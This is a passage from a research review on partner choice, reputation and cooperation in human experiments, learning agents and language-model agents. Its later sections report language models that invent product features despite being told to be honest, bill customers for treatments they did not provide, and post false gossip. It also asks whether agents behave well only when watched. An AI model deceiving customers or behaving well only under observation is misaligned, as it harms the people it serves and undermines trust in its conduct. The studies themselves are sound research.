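Fifteen years later, Barclay and two colleagues failed to find this effect in an experiment with 2,253 online workers (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*). One player divided 50 cents with a recipient, either equally or by keeping 45. Onlookers also had 50 cents each. If the split was unfair, some onlookers could spend up to 45 cents on compensating the recipient, while others could spend it on punishing the unfair player. One onlooker from each pair then played a trust game with a new player, who had 30 cents to send.

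Onlookers spent about 5 cents more when the new player would know what they had done than when their decision stayed secret, and about 8 cents more when the new player would also choose between them. The extra 3 cents could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could also be around 7 cents, more than the estimated effect of being watched.

Batistoni and colleagues suggest that being chosen wasn't attractive enough. In the earlier experiments, chosen players received new money to play with, whereas here they got nothing unless the new player trusted them.

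This may be part of the explanation, but being chosen was still valuable. New players sent 18 cents on average, which tripled to 54, and the recipients kept about two-thirds, or 36 cents. When one potential helper had spent more than the other, new players chose the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. Outdoing a rival was therefore worth about a third of a dollar, roughly twice what onlookers spent on helping.

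The agents in Murray and colleagues' network model know exactly how much trust it takes to beat a rival. The onlookers had no way of knowing this in advance, and they played only once. People may need several attempts to find out, so a single-round game could miss competition that would develop over time. Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation. About a third of the onlookers got at least one question about their incentives wrong, but excluding them didn't change the result.

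### Generosity as a disguise

If generosity attracts partners, a cheat has a reason to act generous until someone chooses them. Barclay and Willer found that people became more sceptical of generosity when others had more to gain by faking it, and concluded that people sometimes fake it.

Players were similarly cautious in Barclay's earlier experiment. Those who could divide their money among three partners sent significantly more to the highest contributor than to the two lowest. But when players had to entrust it to a single partner, the highest contributor received no more than the second or third, and only the lowest received less. Barclay's explanation is that someone faking generosity had the most to gain when one person could receive everything, and that senders could no longer spread the risk.

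They may have been right to be careful, because players who had contributed more to the pot did not return a significantly larger share of the money others entrusted to them. Only the amount players had sent themselves predicted how much they would return. Sending money to another player was thus a better sign of trustworthiness than contributing in public, but possible partners couldn't see it when they made their decisions.

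Batistoni and colleagues found a closer connection, since onlookers who spent more on helping also returned more. However, their analysis combined people who knew that others would see their help with people who helped in secret, so it doesn't show whether generosity still indicates trustworthiness when people use it to compete. Trusting also wasn't very profitable, since recipients returned an average of 33.4% of the tripled money, almost exactly what senders needed to break even.

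Competition might also lead people to reward genuine generosity less. *When Trustors Compete for the Favour of a Trustee*, by Bauernschuster, Falck and Große, is about two people who compete to invest in the same partner. The partner may find it hard to tell whether a large investment is a kindness or an attempt to beat the other investor, and so may return less.

### Do the generous gain?

In two of the studies in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (2006), when contributions were public, the most generous members of a group gained the highest status, and others most often preferred them as partners. In another study in the paper, high-status people behaved more generously than low-status people. Causation may therefore run in both directions, so it is harder to tell outside the laboratory whether someone earned their status through generosity.

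Sylwester and Roberts report in *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games* that cooperation can pay, because a good reputation gives people access to profitable partnerships. However, a popular person can still lose money by being generous.

Sylwester and Roberts later compared partner choice with indirect reciprocity in *Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity* (2013). Twenty groups of four played public goods games until contributions fell, as they usually do. The groups then alternated these games with one of two others. In one, players could give money to someone who would never be able to return it. In the other, they could choose partners with whom they would exchange help.

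Contributions to the pot recovered when players could choose partners, and were higher than when players could only give. Contributing was profitable in both versions because generous players got more back in the other game, and there was some evidence that this return was larger with partner choice.

This supports the view that partner choice encourages generosity more than indirect reciprocity does. But players who could choose their partner could also get something back from that partner, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from being able to choose.

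Barclay thinks the senders in his 2004 experiment favoured generous players because they were investing in a partner rather than rewarding good behaviour. When players knew about the trust game in advance, others entrusted the highest contributors with about half of the possible amount. In other experiments, people who could only reward the highest contributor gave a tenth to a fifth of the possible amount. Barclay's senders also gave some money to the lowest contributors, whom nobody had a reason to reward.

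### Sellers who compete for buyers

The trust game can also represent a market in which buyers pay before they know how good a product is. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) found little trust or honesty when sellers were anonymous. When buyers could identify sellers, efficiency quadrupled but reached only a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's full record made no further difference. Competition, combined with a small amount of information, nearly eliminated the problem.

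*Pricing and Trust* (Huck, Ruchala and Tyran, 2007), by the same three researchers (Lünser then published as Ruchala), shows in more detail how this works. The experiment placed 288 people in 30-round markets, each with four buyers and four sellers. A buyer could always take a simple product of known quality, which earned the buyer 20 points and the seller 15, or instead buy a product whose quality the seller chose after the sale. At a fixed price of 55, a good product of the second kind earned the buyer 30 points and the seller 25, while a bad one earned the buyer 5 and the seller 50. A seller with no customers earned nothing.

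In half of the markets, a computer assigned buyers to sellers at random. In the other half, buyers chose. The researchers also either fixed the price at 55 or let sellers set it themselves. These are the averages:

| | Assigned seller, fixed price | Chosen seller, fixed price | Assigned seller, free price | Chosen seller, free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who took the risk | 51% | 90% | 36% | 85% |
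| Risky purchases of good quality | 73% | 94% | 60% | 80% |
| Buyer's earnings | 649 | 831 | 612 | 1,058 |
| Seller's earnings | 709 | 758 | 653 | 504 |

All the buyers could see every seller's complete record, so information alone can't explain the difference. In a market without choice, a buyer with a dishonest seller could only refuse the risky product, and the seller still earned 15, whereas a seller whose buyer went elsewhere earned nothing.

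At the fixed price, buyers and sellers both earned more when buyers could choose. When sellers could set their own prices, letting buyers choose greatly increased buyers' earnings and reduced sellers'. Competition pushed the average price down from about 58 to 45, and most of the benefit went to the side that chose, as in the star network.

Low prices also made buyers less careful. At a price of 45, a buyer who got a bad product ended up with 15 points, only 5 fewer than the 20 they could have had for certain. At 55, the loss was 15 points. Buyers who took the risk chose the cheapest seller 85% of the time, but the seller with the best record only 58% of the time. Sellers compete on whatever buyers look for, which here was mainly price.

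Quality collapsed at the end of the game in every version, even in the markets with a fixed price and free choice, where nearly all products in the second half had been good until then. Huck and colleagues conclude that competition gave sellers a strategic reason to be honest but did not make them more trustworthy in general.

A real shop seldom knows which customer will be its last, so experiments with a fixed end may exaggerate this problem. Short experiments can also understate the benefits of competition. In all the markets, quality improved with experience, and Huck and colleagues think sellers needed time to understand the value of a good record. Most of the experiments on generosity give people far less time to learn.

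A reputation for honesty also seems to attract customers outside the laboratory. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, cite research on online markets in which buyers were more likely to choose sellers with such a reputation. This finding doesn't show how much more honest the buyers' preference makes sellers.

### Networks whose links can change

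In some models, helping can spread through a fixed network without any reputation if the recipient's gain divided by the helper's loss is greater than the number of partners each individual has. With four partners each, the recipient would have to gain more than four times what the helper loses.

According to *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, experiments suggest that a fixed network is not enough to make people cooperate. The benefits of helping may have been too small in these experiments, or people may have learned from each other that they could gain by free riding. Being able to change partners does help, and it can even improve cooperation in relationships that people cannot leave.

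In contrast, at least one experiment found that partner choice reduced cooperation. In *Cooperation and Reputation in Dynamic Networks*, Corten, Cook and colleagues (2014) varied whether people could choose partners and whether they were embedded in a network through which reputations could spread, testing each separately and both together. They found only limited evidence that reputation helped.

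Corten and colleagues had expected that the two might strengthen or weaken each other. Choice could do harm by shortening relationships. A person who expects their partner to leave anyway has less to lose by cheating, and someone with a bad record can move on, as the cheats do in some of the models.

The chance of being chosen may also affect what people say about each other. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, participants alternated between public goods games and rounds of gossip. They cooperated more when others could select them as partners. Cooperators also sent more honest messages than defectors, especially when groups competed with each other. But in Peters and Fonseca's trust games, first players lied more often to the competing team than to their own.

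Even if partner choice increases cooperation, it may not benefit everyone. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) studied 336 people in groups of eight. They gave some participants more money than others and made some people's contributions more productive, so some people were more attractive as partners for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Partner choice could then increase inequality. An honest person with little to offer might still get few invitations, while a rich or skilled one could behave like the "divas" in Murray's dissertation.

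### How people respond to others' freedom to leave

If people behave well because their partners might leave, they should behave better when leaving is easy. Arai and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how easily participants thought the people around them could form new relationships. They found that participants who thought this was easier reciprocated more and punished less.

Half of the participants in their experiment were also told that they could change partners after two rounds of a trust game with punishment. This had no effect on how much participants punished, and no overall effect on how much they returned. But Americans who thought others were mobile returned more only if they had been told that they could change partners. In Japan, the belief made a difference whether or not participants had been told this.

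The evidence that the belief causes the behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. Participants also answered the questionnaire after playing, and a generally optimistic person might both return more and think that others make friends easily. The comparison between countries doesn't help much. People in Japan usually see fewer opportunities to form new relationships than people in the United States do, but the Japanese participants returned more and punished less.

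Participants also played with computer programs instead of real partners, and they had to imagine that their points were worth money.

Of the 505 participants who could change partners, 38% wanted to. Holding other factors constant, the odds of wanting to leave were more than four times as high if the partner had returned too little, and three times as high if the participant had been punished.

Punishment also seemed to drive away fair partners but not unfair ones, so a person who punishes too readily may be left with the unfair ones. Some participants had returned 40% of the money they received, which left their partner better off and divided the earnings almost equally. Of the 37 who were punished anyway, 27 wanted to leave, compared with about three in ten of those who had returned the same amount and were not punished. Among participants who had returned so little that their partner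 lost money, punishment made no significant difference to whether they wanted to leave.

People seem less put off by someone who punishes a cheat on another person's behalf. In the experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, new players chose the onlooker who had spent more on punishment in 36 of 56 cases, compared with 63 of 65 for helping. Failing to punish was a much weaker sign of untrustworthiness than failing to help.

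### What the choice of a partner reveals about the chooser

A less generous person can sometimes be a more useful partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016), people chose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When both partners were equally fair, people usually preferred the richer one. But they tended to choose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change.

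Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that such a choice can benefit the chooser's reputation. They begin with a simple model in which, for example, a cooperator gives up 1 every round. An able partner provides 5 per round but stays for an average of three rounds, while a willing partner provides 4 and stays for an average of five. The cooperator earns 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 with the able partner and 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 with the willing one.

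A cheat gets help only once, because either partner stops cooperating after being cheated. The cheat therefore earns 5 with the able partner and 4 with the willing one, so the able partner is always the better choice for a cheat. Cooperators may choose either, depending on the numbers, so you learn little about a person from their choosing the able partner. In this model, only a cooperator would choose the willing one.

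In nine studies, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people who chose a willing partner over an able one gained a better moral reputation and were more attractive as partners themselves. These people also gave away more money in an economic game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others.

Once people know that others judge them this way, a cheat could choose a willing partner just to look good. The researchers think this would rarely be worthwhile, because the cheat would soon lose both the partner and the reputation. But their formal model doesn't include the value of looking good, so it can't show how often this would be worthwhile.

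In the network model, an agent's reputation does not depend on whom it invites. If it did, inviting a selfish but well-connected neighbour would be less attractive.

People apply this standard to others more readily than to themselves. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that even those who chose the able partner preferred to deal with people who would choose the willing one. They also cite research in which people said they valued niceness in their friends but passed over nice people for more popular or attractive ones. If praising kindness helps people attract partners, their stated preferences are a poor guide to whom they will choose when the choice affects their own earnings.

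## What learning agents and language models do

In most of the models so far, agents follow rules that a modeller wrote, such as inviting the most trustworthy neighbour. People in experiments bring habits from ordinary life. Agents that learn by trial and error start with neither, so they can show whether payoffs alone lead agents to choose good partners and become good partners themselves.

### Agents that learn from payoffs

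In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring it more reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a version called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much it will earn in total if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a payoff *r* and reaching a new situation *s*′, it updates the estimate:

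*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *α* sets how quickly the agent learns, *γ* sets how much later payoffs count, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available next. The formula has no term for anyone else's welfare. Suppose an agent expected 10 from cheating, but its payoff plus the discounted value of its new situation comes to 14. If *α* is 0.1, the agent raises its estimate to 10.4.

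These agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and when a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cheating therefore earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. When paired at random, the agents quickly learned to cheat and never stopped.

In other runs, each agent began every round by choosing a partner, after seeing what every other agent had done in its last game. The chosen agent couldn't refuse, and any number of others could choose it. Agents earned nothing for choosing well or being popular, except through the games they played. They went through four phases:

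1. For roughly the first 2,500 episodes of training, agents choose partners almost blindly, and nearly all of them learn to cheat.
2. They then learn to pick partners that have just cooperated, and cheat them.
3. From about episode 5,000, agents learn to cheat the exploiters back and to cooperate with other cooperators. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation is the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners cooperated in their last game.
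4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games end in mutual cooperation and the population is fairly stable.

The first phase shows that the freedom to choose partners achieves nothing by itself. If others ignore an agent's record when choosing, its present move doesn't affect who will choose it later, so it does best to take the extra 1.

Agents first learn to recognise cooperators for a selfish reason, since a cheat gets 4 from a cooperator and only 1 from another cheat. Anastassacos and colleagues report that at this stage, around episode 2,500, other agents chose cooperators far more often than cheats, but the cooperators earned about the same. An invitation from a cheat is worth 0 to a cooperator, so a lone cooperator can't profit the way agent 7 did in the seven-agent trust network.

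Retaliation changes this. Agents also see their partner's last move before they decide how to play, and most eventually learn to copy it. The researchers call this tit for tat, but the partner usually made that move against someone else, so it works more like image scoring. It also has the same drawback as image scoring, because an agent that cheats a cheat looks like a cheat itself in the next round, and fewer agents choose it. Agents that always cooperate avoid this penalty and for a time earn the most, although they depend on the retaliators to keep cheats in check.

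In Roberts's 2015 model, partner choice removed that drawback because donors never had to refuse anyone. The drawback returns here because agents have to play with whoever chooses them. If agents could refuse, retaliation would probably matter less.

Cooperation also depends on agents sometimes acting at random. They picked a random move 5% of the time and a random partner 10% of the time, which gave them a chance to discover that cooperation could benefit them. With more randomness, they passed through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too little, they failed to reach the cooperative phase even after twice as many episodes.

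These agents really do compete to be chosen, and their cooperation comes from payoffs rather than instructions or built-in kindness.

### When more information helps cheats

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) began with learning agents that could not choose their partners. They placed 32 agents on networks, and each agent played with neighbours picked at random. On networks with randomly placed links, most runs ended with every agent cheating when more than about a fifth of all possible links existed.

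Their explanation starts with a pair of agents that keep meeting. Cooperating takes 1 from an agent and gives its partner 5, before the researchers shift and rescale the payoffs. Against a partner that retaliates, an agent does best to cooperate if *γ* is above 1/5. But an agent with many neighbours will probably face someone else next time, which has much the same effect as caring less about the future.

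The length of the routes between agents also seems to matter. In one type of network, the researchers kept the number of links constant and rewired some of them to create shortcuts. Cheating still increased, probably because it could spread across the population in fewer steps.

More neighbours mean more cheating here because agents can't choose among them, whereas in the trust network more neighbours usually meant more rivals and more trust. When Son and colleagues let agents choose partners in a population where everyone was linked to everyone else, mutual cooperation became common. They didn't test partner choice on sparser networks, so their results don't show which network shape it works best on.

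They also varied how many of each other's past moves agents could see. When agents saw only the last move, a cheat couldn't tell an agent that always cooperates from a retaliator that had just cooperated. Seeing the last five or ten moves let cheats tell them apart and seek out the safest victims, because a retaliator's record usually includes some cheating. The population still became cooperative, but mutual cooperation peaked after around 100,000 rounds, compared with about 50,000 when agents saw one move.

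Telling agents who their partner was reduced cooperation more. When they saw their partner's identity and last move, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The researchers think identities made learning easier for cheats than for cooperators, because a cheat only has to find one good victim, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn how to treat each of the many agents that choose it. When agents saw the last five or ten moves along with the identity, mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

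Permanent names, which Friedman and Resnick recommend as a protection against cheats, help honest players who can look up a stranger's record and turn the stranger down. These agents had little record to look up and couldn't refuse to play, so the result only seems to contradict that recommendation. The result is closer to the earlier example in which a selfish leader took advantage of a follower because it knew the follower's trust level.

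### Learning what counts as a good reputation

In most models of reputation, the researcher decides which actions improve an agent's score. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the agents learn this themselves. Each of ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for everyone and shares its scores with its neighbours. The agents aren't told that a high score is good. Each learns how to combine its neighbours' scores with its own, how to change a score after dealing with someone, and how to act on the resulting scores.

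This method, called COOPER, penalises an agent during training for straying from its neighbours' average opinion, although the researchers describe it as learning entirely from game payoffs. The penalty makes it easier for the population to agree. Agents also can't lie about their scores.

In one test, a single COOPER agent joined a population of agents that cooperated only with those whose score was above 0.5. Without it, they would all have cheated. The COOPER agent cooperated often enough that the others began to cooperate with it, and it gave them better scores in return, so they began to cooperate with each other too.

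In a mixed population, it cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperated no matter how others treated them. When agent 7 set a separate trust level for each neighbour, it could treat agent 6 worst for the same reason.

Populations made up only of COOPER agents also learned to cooperate, and they cooperated most on networks with a few highly connected hubs. Cooperation fell when the researchers removed gossip and never developed when they removed the part that learns from direct experience.

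On fully connected networks, the rules these agents learned tended to have them cheat partners after mutual cooperation and cooperate with them after mutual cheating. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding good conduct, and it is quite unlike the leading eight. A population can therefore cooperate without learning what people would recognise as a good reputation.

Rewarding agents directly for their reputations may not work better. An earlier method, LR2, multiplies an agent's payoff by 0.5 + 0.5 × its score during training. If an agent loses 0.1 by helping a cheat, the training counts this as a loss of 0.05 when its score is 0 and 0.1 when its score is 1. LR2 therefore discourages the agents with the best reputations most strongly from helping first, although it also gives their gains more weight. Song and colleagues attribute LR2's weaker results to this discouragement.

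COOPER agents meet at random, so they don't compete to be chosen. Their reputations affect only how partners treat them.

### Language models that gossip

Language models learn from human writing before they play any game, so when they cooperate, they may be responding to incentives, following a prompt or repeating a habit from training. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same eight models in games where cooperation should benefit the player and games where it shouldn't, which provides a way to separate these explanations.

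In the main experiment, nine agents running on the same model took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could give up 1 so that the recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so recipients couldn't return the favour. In the version with gossip, called ALIGN, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone.

The prompts told agents to maximise their own payoffs, warned donors that messages might affect how others treated them, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. In theory, selfish agents should cooperate only if there is gossip, the game has no known end and *γ* is at least 1/5, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. These are the percentages of decisions in which donors helped:

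| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end, *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
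| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |

*γ* is 0.99 unless the table lists another value. Selfish agents should cooperate only in the second column of results. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini match this pattern almost perfectly, so incentives seem to explain their behaviour. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in all three versions with gossip, including the two where it couldn't benefit, so its cooperation looks more like a habit.

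Changes to the prompt affected some models more than others. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini still cooperated in every case when the prompt didn't explain equilibria. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely when the researchers removed the step in which agents reflect on past rounds. The models' training data probably included a good deal of game theory, so even the models that follow incentives may be applying the mechanism rather than discovering it.

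Some of the gossip was false. For example, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and a Qwen agent accused a generous donor of defecting. Agents still isolated a player that never gave. Most models also did better than two attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

The wording of the gossip messages seems to help cooperation. When the researchers replaced each message with a 1 or a 0 and didn't explain which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when the researchers explained the numbers, several models cooperated less than they had with gossip.

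### A market with reviews but little choice

The donation game tests indirect reciprocity, since donors can't choose whom to help. Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six buyers and six sellers, which looks more like partner choice. Each seller decides whether to make a good or a bad product, and each buyer decides whether to order a customised or a standard version. Here are the payoffs, with the seller's first:

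| | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller makes good product** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Seller makes bad product** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Buyers can post reviews of sellers. The paper describes buyers as selecting a seller, but in its printed prompts, each buyer already has a seller and can only refuse to buy. Refusing brings the buyer nothing, while a standard order always brings at least 1, so a sensible buyer never refuses. A dishonest seller therefore loses only the more profitable customised orders and doesn't lose customers to a rival.

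A seller known for bad products can expect standard orders worth 1 each. A seller of good products earns 2 from a customised order and nothing from a standard one, so it needs customised orders more than half the time to do better. These are the averages without and with reviews for four of the eight models:

| Model | Good products | Customised orders | Seller's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
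| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 11% → 99% | 8% → 95% | 1.06 → 1.91 |
| o4-mini | 82% → 83% | 27% → 72% | 0.72 → 1.61 |
| Kimi-K2 | 26% → 99% | 15% → 38% | 1.05 → 0.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% → 80% | 1% → 35% | 0.96 → 0.81 |

With DeepSeek, reviews made sellers honest and buyers trusting, and both sides gained. With o4-mini, sellers were already mostly honest, and reviews mainly led buyers to trust them. With Kimi-K2 and Llama, reviews led sellers to improve their products, but the sellers earned less because most buyers kept placing standard orders. Their honesty is therefore weak evidence that a good reputation is profitable.

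### Reputation compared with other remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points. When they played only once, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected, so modern models seem to have no general habit of cooperating in such games.

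The researchers then measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each remedy achieved:

| Remedy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with records of partners' past partners too | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

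In theory, all of these remedies can support full cooperation, although Tewolde and colleagues' result for repetition and reputation requires that another round be likely enough. In the experiments, the chance of another round was 80%, which is enough for all four games. As with the trust-setting game, agents may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

Under the reputation remedy, agents see what their partner did in the last three rounds, but a computer assigns them a new partner at random each time. They can't avoid a cheat or seek out a cooperator, so the low scores are not evidence against partner choice.

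The language models made poor use of records. As expected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Extra information about past partners made the problem worse.

These results are much less encouraging than those from the gossip study, where DeepSeek cooperated in every case. Several differences could explain this. Agents in the gossip study faced copies of themselves, while CoopEval mixed different models. Helping was also more valuable in the gossip study, where giving up 1 brought the other player 5, compared with 2 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Finally, agents that gossip share their opinion of an act, while models given a list of past moves have to judge those moves themselves.

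Mixing models may hurt reputation especially, because a few models that defect can spoil many other agents' records. When the researchers simulated a population that gradually switched to the more successful models, the share of the possible gain achieved under repeated play rose from 59% to 99%. They couldn't run the same test for reputation.

### Buyers who choose the cheapest expert

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) lets agents choose their partners. Its markets resemble car repair or medicine, where only the expert knows what the customer needs. Four experts and four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1, deal with each other for 16 rounds.

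Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability. A small treatment costs the expert 2 to provide and fixes only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. Experts post their prices, and each consumer either picks an expert or stays out of the market and gets 1.6. An expert that nobody picks earns nothing, so experts compete to be chosen.

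Consumers chose mainly on price. They stayed away at first, but the experts cut their prices, and from round 4 almost every consumer bought. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff nearly always planned to provide the small treatment and charge for the big one. GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective behaved much the same way.

Price competition pushed the price of the big treatment down to between 4 and 6. Providing it cost 6, so an expert that treated a big problem properly would have broken even at best. Consumers also did badly. If an expert always provides the small treatment and charges 5, the consumer gains 5 half the time and loses 5 half the time, for an average of 0, compared with the 1.6 it could have had by staying out.

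Under one of the rules tested, experts had to charge for the treatment they actually provided, and competition could have made them honest. An expert that charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to provide the wrong one. Its customers would gain 5 on average. A buyer that understood this would prefer that expert to a cheaper one whose prices rewarded cheating, but the GPT-5.1 consumers looked at how high the prices were rather than at the incentives they gave experts.

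In some markets, consumers could recognise experts they had used before. When experts were self-interested, this reduced consumers' combined earnings over the 16 rounds from $160 with anonymous experts to $55, less than the $102 they would have earned if they had all stayed out. When experts had no stated objective, recognition raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184 and made experts slightly more honest.

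This test limited what reputation could do. Consumers couldn't share their experiences, and everyone knew when the game would end, so in theory a selfish expert had no reason to protect its reputation. The experts in each market also ran on the same model with the same instructions. When nearly all of them cheat, a consumer that leaves one has no honest expert to switch to. As in McNamara and colleagues' model, choosiness helps only if potential partners differ.

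Prompts mattered much more than reputation. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to care only about fairness or to maximise the joint payoff, the experts almost stopped cheating consumers out of proper treatment. Those maximising the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money overall, which no real business could sustain.

### Making lies cost sales

Competition can also directly encourage lying. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as merchants and write product listings in a simulated marketplace. Buyers choose the most appealing listing, so a merchant can win sales by inventing features. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure invented features in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on the model.

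These merchants compete to be chosen as directly as the agents in the trust network do. But buyers see what the merchants claim, not how they behave, so buyers reward the merchants who make the best claims.

The researchers assume that the platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. They designed a penalty, CARP, that lowers a merchant's rating by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

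Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaint rates up to the threshold *τ*, which is 0.075 in the main setting, so that honest merchants don't suffer for the occasional mistaken complaint. Merchants with lower ratings then make fewer sales.

The penalty is harsher for merchants with better ratings. With *λ* = 3.6, the same excess of complaints brings a penalty 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with a rating near zero. The researchers adjust the penalty this way because they assume that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less often when it misleads them. Without the adjustment, merchants with better ratings would be penalized less for the same lies.

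Penalising lies this way protected buyers even when merchants kept lying, because those merchants' ratings fell and they sold less. To get merchants to stop lying, the researchers also had to add a short note to a merchant's prompt whenever its rating dropped, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them.

With the note, merchants on all four models tested invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales than when it didn't. The researchers compared the note with a placebo note given at the same times, and conclude that the models weren't simply reacting to being asked to reflect. The incentive therefore changed the merchants' behavior, but only when a prompt drew their attention to it. Explaining the rating system in advance did not produce the same self-correction.

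## Is an agent trustworthy if it behaves well only to be chosen?

An agent that behaves well to attract partners loses that reason when no one can see what it does. The merchants in the simulated marketplace became more honest when complaints cut their sales, but buyers complain only about lies they notice. This problem doesn't arise in Murray and colleagues' network, because partners see every sacrifice an agent makes or refuses. In real life, people can often help a partner, or let them down, without anyone finding out.

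### Help that nobody sees

A self-interested agent can have a reason to help in secret. Animals that rest in a tree's shade gain by keeping the tree alive, even though it can't notice or return their help. This self-interest in another's continued welfare is called a stake. Barclay (2025) uses this example in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* to introduce a model of how much partners should help each other when nobody is watching.

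Suppose Ann and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each gives up *c* per round to bring the other *b*. After every round they have a probability *w* of playing another, so from any round onwards they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds together. Having Bob as a partner is therefore worth

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)

to Ann. But Bob may drop out because he falls ill, goes bankrupt or moves away. Ann can give up *a*, once, to raise his chance of staying from *w* to *w* + Δ*w*. If she loses him, she finds an equally good replacement with probability *f*.

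Her help makes a difference only if she would otherwise have lost Bob and failed to replace him. The chance of that is (1 − *f*)Δ*w*, so unseen help pays when

(1 − *f*) · Δ*w* · (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.8, the partnership lasts five rounds on average and is worth 10 to Ann. Suppose that helping Bob would cut her risk of losing him from 20% to 10%, so that Δ*w* = 0.1. If she has a 10% chance of replacing him, she should give up at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 to help. If she has a 90% chance, she should give up at most 0.1. So if helping requires her to give up 0.5, she helps Bob when he is hard to replace but not when he is easy to replace, even though he has behaved equally well in both cases.

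Ann has a further reason to help if Bob and his possible replacement are both watching. Let *d* be the chance that they treat a failure to help as cheating and never cooperate with her again. Help then pays when

[(1 − *f*)Δ*w* + *d*(*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*)] · (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

The new term is the chance that Ann would have had a partner without helping, multiplied by the chance that her refusal loses her that partner. As replacement gets easier, Ann has less stake in Bob but more to lose from a bad reputation. The loss of reputation matters more, and partner choice therefore encourages seen help, when

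*d* > Δ*w*/(1 − *w*).

The right-hand side is the share of the danger that Ann's help would remove, which is one half in the example. This is the most she should give up to help Bob:

| | Replacement unlikely (*f* = 0.1) | Replacement likely (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Others see, *d* = 0.25 | 2.95 | 2.55 |
| Others see, *d* = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Others see, *d* = 1 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

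So when partners are easy to replace, agents have less reason to give help that nobody sees, but more reason to give help that others see if those observers are likely enough to hold a refusal against them. Barclay warns that this may produce superficial cooperation, in which agents help in public but switch partners when their current one is in real trouble.

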